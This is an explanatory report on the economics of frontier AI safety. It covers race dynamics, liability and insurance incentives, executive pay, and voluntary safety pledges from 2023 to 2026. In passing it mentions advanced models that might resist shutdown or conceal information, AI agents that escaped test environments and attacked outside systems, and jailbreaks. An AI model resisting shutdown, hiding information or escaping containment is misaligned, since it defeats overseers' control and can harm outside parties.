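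The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model with one race, one winner and the same level of enmity in every team. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A smaller accident usually hurts the company that caused it more than its rivals, and to that extent companies will take more care than the model predicts.

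Some AI safety researchers make an evolutionary argument that does not require anyone to calculate payoffs. Companies differ in how cautious they are. If the less cautious ones grow faster, they can buy more chips, and others copy their methods. Eventually, most of the surviving developers exercise little caution, even if none of their managers ever decided to be reckless. Something similar could happen to AI systems if customers keep choosing the ones with the fewest limits.

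This kind of selection takes time and requires some companies to fail, and so far the frontier labs have had too much money to fail quickly. Alphabet and Meta can draw on advertising revenue, and Anthropic has large cash reserves. The argument is more worrying for companies such as OpenAI that must keep persuading investors to cover their losses. It also depends on which conduct the market rewards, and regulators or customers can change that.

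### The argument for taking part

If competition is this dangerous, a company that fears AI needs a good reason to join in. The usual argument has five premises:

1. Other companies or governments will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company does.
2. The danger depends on how developers build and test it.
3. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models and influence its rivals and lawmakers in ways that an outsider cannot.
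4. The company will stay more careful than its rivals even when this costs it money.
5. The good it does in this way outweighs the harm of adding a strong competitor to the race.

If all five premises are true, the company should stay at the frontier. Amodei (2026) defends the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and adds that how a company builds AI "matters enormously" when many others can build it. The third premise dates from Anthropic's early years. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the company's belief that leading on safety required building advanced models, not just writing about them.

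The first premise is plausible but leaves out timing. Others may well build the same technology eventually, but a strong new competitor can speed up its arrival and leave everybody less time to prepare. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices because these attract staff and customers. He replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which leads others to do the same. He also thinks that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

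Amodei answers that setting an example works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job.

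The story is evidence for the third premise, though it comes from an interested party, and it gives little support to the fifth. Testing the fifth would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. The race model cannot be used to test the fifth premise either. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous in that model, but it has no team that cares more about safety than the others, so it leaves out the difference that is supposed to justify Anthropic's entry.

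The fourth premise would be easier to believe if Anthropic said when it would leave the race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would make that judgement itself, the evidence is ambiguous, and its shareholders have a great deal at stake.

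### What the leading companies say and do

Companies describe their position much as the models do. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its precautions could make its AI models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Later that year, Anthropic argued in a report summarised by Fudan University that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without making the world safer. It therefore preferred a joint pause by labs in several countries.

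These statements are weak evidence that the dilemma is real, because a free rider would make them too. Some of what Anthropic told investors also points towards the trust game. It warned that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives every lab some interest in the others being cautious.

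There is better evidence that the leaders are close together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports his estimate that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in making Anthropic's delays look expensive, but Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. It cites research institute Epoch AI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the closed ones by only about four months.

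A delay of a few months can therefore use up most of a lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the race model, a leader takes the fewest precautions when a rival is this close behind.

Yet Anthropic did wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although smaller-scale research continued. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have done this. Either the delay hurt Anthropic less than the simple table implies, or its managers care about something besides winning. Delay may do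 less harm when companies are close, since a careful company can also catch up if followers routinely close a gap within months.

### The argument from China

American companies and officials often say that they cannot slow down because China will not. In his first essay on pacing AI development, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because any further slowing would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He puts that lead at six to 12 months at most, according to Freedom Bunker.

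Chinese AI progress is fast partly because Chinese developers follow American companies. They can train on the output of American models or adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. If American labs held each new model back for another six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. Nobody has tried either policy on this scale, so these are informed guesses, but they suggest that the usual argument, which treats the speed of Chinese progress as fixed, overstates how much of their lead American companies would lose in a modest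 slowdown.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that better estimates would settle the matter. On a visit to Washington she asked people how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the argument for staying ahead rules out slowing down even when that would be safe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because the prize is smaller than enthusiasts think and racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the trust game, for example, if the United States announces that it will race whatever happens, China has no reason to hold back, even if it would have preferred both countries to be careful.

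Lifland, who works on AI forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei asks for too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so the United States should pause soon to show China that it is serious and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he doesn't think every slowdown would let China win the race. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

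## Where safety pays and where it does not

A careful company would have less to fear from its rivals if customers preferred careful suppliers. Amodei says they do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune in late 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success therefore follows from its goal of building safe AI.

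### What customers and staff reward

A business that uses an AI model to serve customers has good reason to want a reliable one. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented, one of several such cases in AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A supplier whose models make fewer of these mistakes can charge more, or at least keep its customers. Finding a problem early can also save money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that it may discover what a model can do only after releasing it, and may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify" it at great expense.

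Anthropic presents safety to investors as part of what they are buying. It describes its legal form on the cover of the prospectus as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, its managers expected a reputation for safety to appeal to investors more than the sacrifices needed to reduce the danger.

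There is little independent evidence that customers pay for safety. By November 2025, Anthropic had 32% of the market for language models sold to businesses, more than any competitor, and a reputation as the safer choice, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). But a business might equally have chosen Claude because it was good at writing code. Customers who stayed with Anthropic spent about nine times as much in 2026 as a year earlier, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. They evidently liked the product, but their reasons can't be inferred from their spending.

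The slowdown in growth is a little more informative. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The Los Angeles Times columnist says that corporate customers are cutting back on AI generally because of rising fees and doubts about its value. Buyers seem to respond mainly to quality and price. A better test would compare two models of equal price and ability but different safety records, but frontier models are rarely so well matched.

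Some employees also prefer a careful company. In 2025, Meta was offering AI researchers very large pay packages, including more than $200 million for one researcher from Apple. Amodei said that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk" to Zuckerberg, according to Entrepreneur's *'We Don't Negotiate'*. He said that Anthropic had lost fewer people than other companies because of its mission. The staff also had a financial reason to stay. Anthropic had just offered to buy back some of their shares at a $61.5 billion valuation, and it was already close to raising money at $170 billion.

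### Who bears the harm and who can see it

Customers punish a fault most reliably when it hurts them and they notice it. If a coding assistant breaks a retailer's website, the retailer finds out within hours and can change supplier.

Customers are less likely to leave over harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that scientists do not yet fully understand how regular use of its products affects mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour. Someone who grows lonelier over two years of talking to a chatbot may never suspect the chatbot, and may use it more because they are lonely. In that case the company earns more because of the harm, at least until somebody discovers it.

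People who are not a company's customers cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that Google's AI search summaries included a false claim that the state attorney general had sued it, and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled contracts. It is suing Google for more than $110 million. The British engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfake copies of their colleagues. The deepfake software did what the fraudsters wanted, so its maker had no dissatisfied customer.

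Courts can make companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders. In July 2026 a court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. That is about a third of Anthropic's revenue for 2025, but less than a tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. A fast-growing company may therefore gain by acting first and paying later. Victims also need to identify who harmed them and prove it, which is hard for someone defrauded by an anonymous scammer.

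Customers can learn very little about a company's risk of causing a rare catastrophe from its track record. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced models might "resist shutdown" or conceal information, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Suppose one company runs a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, which gives it about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A more careful rival with a 0.1% annual risk has about a 99% chance. After ten years, both would probably have clean records, even though the first company had run ten times the risk each year.

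### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call people or companies **judgment-proof** if they cannot pay all the damages a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens their incentive to prevent harm. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of harm the same as one that causes $30,000, because in either case he can lose only what he has. He will therefore spend too little on preventing the larger accident.

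The same arithmetic applies to a company worth $1 trillion about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Suppose a precaution costing $30 billion would remove the risk.

| | Society as a whole | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion at most |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $100 billion | $10 billion at most |
| Cost of the precaution | $30 billion | $30 billion |
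| Net result of buying it | gain of $70 billion | loss of at least $20 billion |

The precaution is well worth its cost to society but not to shareholders. Larger damages would not change the company's decision, because it already stands to lose everything it has. It would buy the precaution only if the company itself were worth more than $3 trillion, since 1% of $3 trillion is $30 billion. A richer company is safer in this respect because it has more to lose.

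The example assumes **strict liability**, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a **negligence** rule, under which the company pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose the best precaution costs $8 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the company only $5 billion in expected losses, so the company doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, the precaution removes the company's liability, which is worth up to $10 billion, so the company buys it. But courts must be able to say what proper care is, and nobody has settled this for frontier models.

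Later economists found exceptions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions in which a company that could not pay for an accident takes more care than it should. One reason is that victims can no longer claim money already spent on safety, so the company gets precautions at a discount. With a 1% chance of an accident, though, the discount is only about one cent in the dollar, far too small to make the $30 billion precaution worthwhile for the company.

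The table also leaves out executives' fear for their own lives. Unlike financial loss, this fear is not capped by the company's assets, but it restrains executives less if they expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

Shavell considered several remedies, including direct safety regulation, criminal penalties and making other parties, such as a parent company, share the liability. Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. He later warned in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) that these two requirements can also keep out companies that have few assets but do worthwhile work.

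### When only revenue is easy to measure

Some precautions are worth their cost even to shareholders, but employees still have to find time for them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure, and one teacher in South Carolina even gave her students the answers.

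In a simple version of the model, an employee divides her time between raising revenue and improving safety. Her pay is:

fixed wage + *a* × measured revenue + *b* × measured safety

She finds an hour of either task equally tiring. If another hour on revenue adds $100 to her pay and another hour on safety adds $20, she will spend every hour on revenue, unless something other than pay matters to her. The company could raise the safety bonus, *b*, until an hour of either task pays the same. But a year without an accident may result from good work or luck, so a large safety bonus would make her pay depend partly on luck, and she would want extra money for accepting that risk.

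Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it can be better to reduce *a* instead. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though revenue is easy to measure. This requires people who will do some work without a bonus, as many AI researchers seem willing to do.

They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or forbidding whatever draws effort away. A frontier lab could pay its safety team a fixed wage and ban any release until the team has finished its tests. But someone must still choose the release date, and that decision combines both tasks however the company divides the rest of the work.

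Frontier labs do not appear to follow this advice closely. Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, about three-quarters of it in shares and options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Anthropic says the awards vest over time to keep its leaders and align their interests with long-term shareholder value. The executives' 2026 awards depend on their staying at the company and on the share listing going ahead, neither of which is a measure of safety.

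Other technology companies also pay their leaders mainly in shares. Reuters reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, published by The Straits Times, that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, earned $10.9 million in 2025, or $213.9 million counting changes in the value of shares he had not yet received. SpaceX has promised Musk extra voting shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars.

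Lower-ranking staff at Anthropic hold shares too. In the 2025 buyback, employees with at least two years at the company could each sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A safety researcher with no revenue target may therefore still become much richer if a model sells well.

Paying executives in shares encourages some kinds of safety. The share price falls if a model damages customers' systems, and if the shares vest slowly, executives have reason to worry about next year's accidents as well as this year's sales. But a share price cannot fall below zero, so executives lose no more on their shares from a catastrophe than from an accident just large enough to bankrupt the company. A judgment-proof company faces the same limit, because it cannot pay more in damages than it has.

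The chair of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors receives a fixed annual fee, broadly in line with the model. Outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, annual share awards worth $325,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The directors therefore have more to gain from a higher share price than the people who elect them, who have little to gain.

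### What insurers have done

Insurance could correct some of these incentives by making a company pay for risk in advance. In the trillion-dollar example, a fair premium for $10 trillion of cover would be $100 billion. If the insurer waived the premium for a company that took the $30 billion precaution, the company would save a net $70 billion.

This works only if the insurer can see what the company does. In Shavell's example, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear power plant has installed a safety device, but has more trouble checking how well the plant trains its operators. If the insurer cannot tell, the plant has less reason to train them than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Shavell also showed that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover, since most of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

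So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk. In 2025, AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In July that year the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for much of the US market, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes some defamation claims.

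The forms became available for use in January 2026. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt them or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). By the end of July, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These records are regulatory filings, so they do not show how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, said insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

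These insurance exclusions are broad and mainly affect businesses that use AI. A builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it. This gives the builder a reason to use AI less or to check its work, but the builder gets no discount for choosing a safer model. A frontier lab would be affected only if enough customers stopped buying from it or demanded that it share their losses.

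The labs cannot buy nearly enough insurance. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re was offering up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest labs would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover does not exist.

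Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. They are more afraid of a fault in one widely used model that harms thousands of businesses at once, because insurance depends on most customers not having accidents at the same time. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident.

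Where insurance is available, it may improve conduct a little. Before selling a policy, insurers often run simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes, which serves as an outside audit. They also ask for evaluation results and rules on human oversight, and may later refuse a claim if the answers were wrong, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). This gives a company a reason to keep honest records and follow its own rules. But the simulations are better at counting ordinary errors than at estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that some policies also cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, or exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Such an exclusion could rule out frontier models, which fit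 that description rather well.

No frontier lab is widely known to have delayed a model because an insurer objected. *The AI Exclusion Wave*, in The National Law Review, predicts that AI exclusions will spread to the policies that protect directors from lawsuits. That could make insurance matter more to labs' decisions, because directors would risk more of their own money. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses instead. Unless the government charged riskier companies more, this would shift the cost to taxpayers without giving anyone a reason to reduce the risk.

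### What the market will pay for

Companies can expect to recover the cost of safety work that also makes the product better or prevents lawsuits. They have much less commercial reason to pay for other safety work.

| Spending | Who is protected | Market support |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing wrong answers and broken code | Customers, who soon notice | Strong |
| Keeping customers' data secure | Customers, who notice after a breach | Fairly strong |
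| Studying long-term effects on users | Users, who may never notice | Weak |
| Preventing fraud and defamation | Outsiders | As strong as the threat of lawsuits |
| Making AI agents easier to control | Customers now, perhaps everyone later | Strong where it improves reliability |
| Delaying a model to remove a small risk of catastrophe | Everyone | Weak |
| Developing safety methods for rivals to use | Everyone | Weak, apart from help with recruitment |

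Amodei's case depends most on the work to make agents easier to control. If the methods that stop an agent from deleting a customer's files would also keep a far more capable system under control, customers are already paying for some protection against catastrophe. But a model could pass every commercial test and still behave dangerously in a rare situation no customer has encountered. Searching for that fault might take months without giving the company anything new to sell.

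## Pledges made to governments, 2023 to 2026

Three times between 2023 and 2026, governments asked the leading AI companies to promise safety work that customers would not pay for, instead of requiring it by law. None of the pledges included a penalty, but outsiders could check some of the promises much more easily than others.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
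|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Testing, security and openness, under eight headings | A published safety framework with limits on risk | Four layers of internal control and outside audit |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
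| What outsiders could check | Mostly what companies chose to publish | Whether a framework existed and what it contained | Whether a company had an auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty in the text | None | None | None |

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would:

1. test models by trying to make them misbehave, known as red-teaming, with outside as well as inside testers;
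2. share information about dangers with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
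8. use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the pledge notable for singling out frontier models. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited any promise about particular models to those more powerful overall than anything already released. This exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it also exempted any new model slightly weaker than the best one on the market. The September version partly closed this gap by comparing new models with the signing company's own best model instead. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

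O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the promises of outside oversight did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that companies already red-teamed their models before release. The red-teaming pledge therefore committed them only to continue what they were already doing.

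Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, says the administration knew that promises alone would not be enough. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Biden therefore backed the promises with an executive order, which Trump overrode after taking office. Nobody withdrew the promises, so they remained in place.

After a year, compliance was patchy, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the labs, said that most companies technically kept most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The pledge was worded so loosely that this arguably counted as compliance.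 Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge explicitly mentioned that test. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

### How 16 companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 pledge. It grades companies only on what they promised, whereas the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades safety practices more broadly.

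Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge. They looked for proof in what each of the 16 signatories had itself published by the end of 2024. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

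OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The published average is 52%, while a longer version of the study gives 53%. The company scores listed in the longer version total 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%, in line with the published figure. The higher average appears to come from a different score for Adobe. The list gives Adobe 11 points, but a score of 15 would raise the overall average to 53.3% and make the averages for two groups that include Adobe match the printed ones. The difference does not affect any of the main findings.

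The results for single indicators are more revealing than the average.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the pledge | 2 |
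| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. This is one of the more important promises because a thief who copies the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the company's safeguards. But it fitted some signatories badly because they develop few models of their own.

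The highest average, 92%, was for the promise to label AI-generated sound and images. Wang and colleagues gave the points by default to several companies that made no models that generate them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The 17% therefore reflects an unknown mix of poor protection and secrecy. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

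High scores need similar caution. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. OpenAI got credit for red-teaming its models, but in the same year a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed GPT-4o's internal tests through in one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Transformer reported in mid-2024 that OpenAI's rewards for outsiders who report flaws did not cover problems with its models, yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for that promise at the end of the year. Either OpenAI had changed the programme, or Transformer and the researchers interpreted the promise's vague wording differently.

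The study also cannot show that the pledge changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories' conduct before and after July 2023, or with that of similar companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the promises.

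### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American labs, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below the thresholds. This commitment went much further than the White House pledge, because keeping it could mean abandoning a product. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether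 a model had reached them. As Transformer noted two months later, no binding US rule ensured that companies would keep their promises.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so those frameworks are weak evidence that the pledge had any effect. Better evidence comes from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, which all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

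xAI produced only a draft by then and promised a revised version within three months. It published the final framework in August 2025, about three months after its own new deadline. Mistral and Zhipu published nothing comparable in time for the summit. Neither suffered any formal consequence, because the commitments gave no government the power to impose one.

Companies and their critics have also argued about safety reports on individual models. The White House signatories promised a report for each significant new model within the pledge's scope, but did not say when they would publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card, a short document on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google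 denied. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and did not publish its model card until August.

Google and OpenAI both relied on terms that the pledges did not define precisely. A company can delay or skip a report and still claim it kept its pledge if an experiment open to paying customers does not count as a "release", or if only the company's best model counts as "frontier".

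### The accord of September 2026

The newest pledge followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

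It has four layers, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out almost word for word. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

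Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, which would go beyond the 2023 pledge. The published wording is weaker because it mentions an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not require continuing access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method.

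Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, criticizes the pact's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He complains that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have these controls, a statement nobody could ever prove false. In the firmer final lines, the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is a promise, but each company still decides how strong its controls need to be, which is Tom Wheeler's main criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), an article for Brookings.

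### Toothless, or flexible and enforceable?

Many critics think the accord changes nothing. Every signatory already had all four layers, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, and the accord contains less than any of them had publicly demanded that month. Amodei, for example, had called for embedded evaluators and a slower pace of development. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus points out that the accord does not mention pace, and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, points out that it sets out no consequences for a breach.

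AI Central, a blog hostile to the large labs, probably overstates how much was already in place. Sanger writes only that many of the executives were already taking these steps. Two months later, the White House was still setting dates for the companies to form internal teams and hire auditors, which suggests that not all six had already done so.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favourably. It likes that companies can choose their own auditors and adapt their controls as the technology changes, without waiting for a government licence. It also thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that broke its promise.

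Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Google policy lead, explains in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) how a voluntary promise can acquire some legal force. US law forbids deceptive trade practices, so if a company publicly commits to something and then fails to do it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived people.

The argument is stronger for the accord's specific promises than for its vague ones. The FTC could easily show that a company had promised to hire an auditor and had not done so, but it would struggle to show that a company's controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Enforcement of this kind applies only to companies that make promises, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep future promises vague.

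The Cato Institute also warns that the FTC would have no promise to enforce against a new lab that never signed, unless courts came to treat the accord as the industry's normal standard of care. It adds that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short, so officials could use it against companies they dislike, or do nothing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, according to AI Central, although his agency was already investigating several of the labs.

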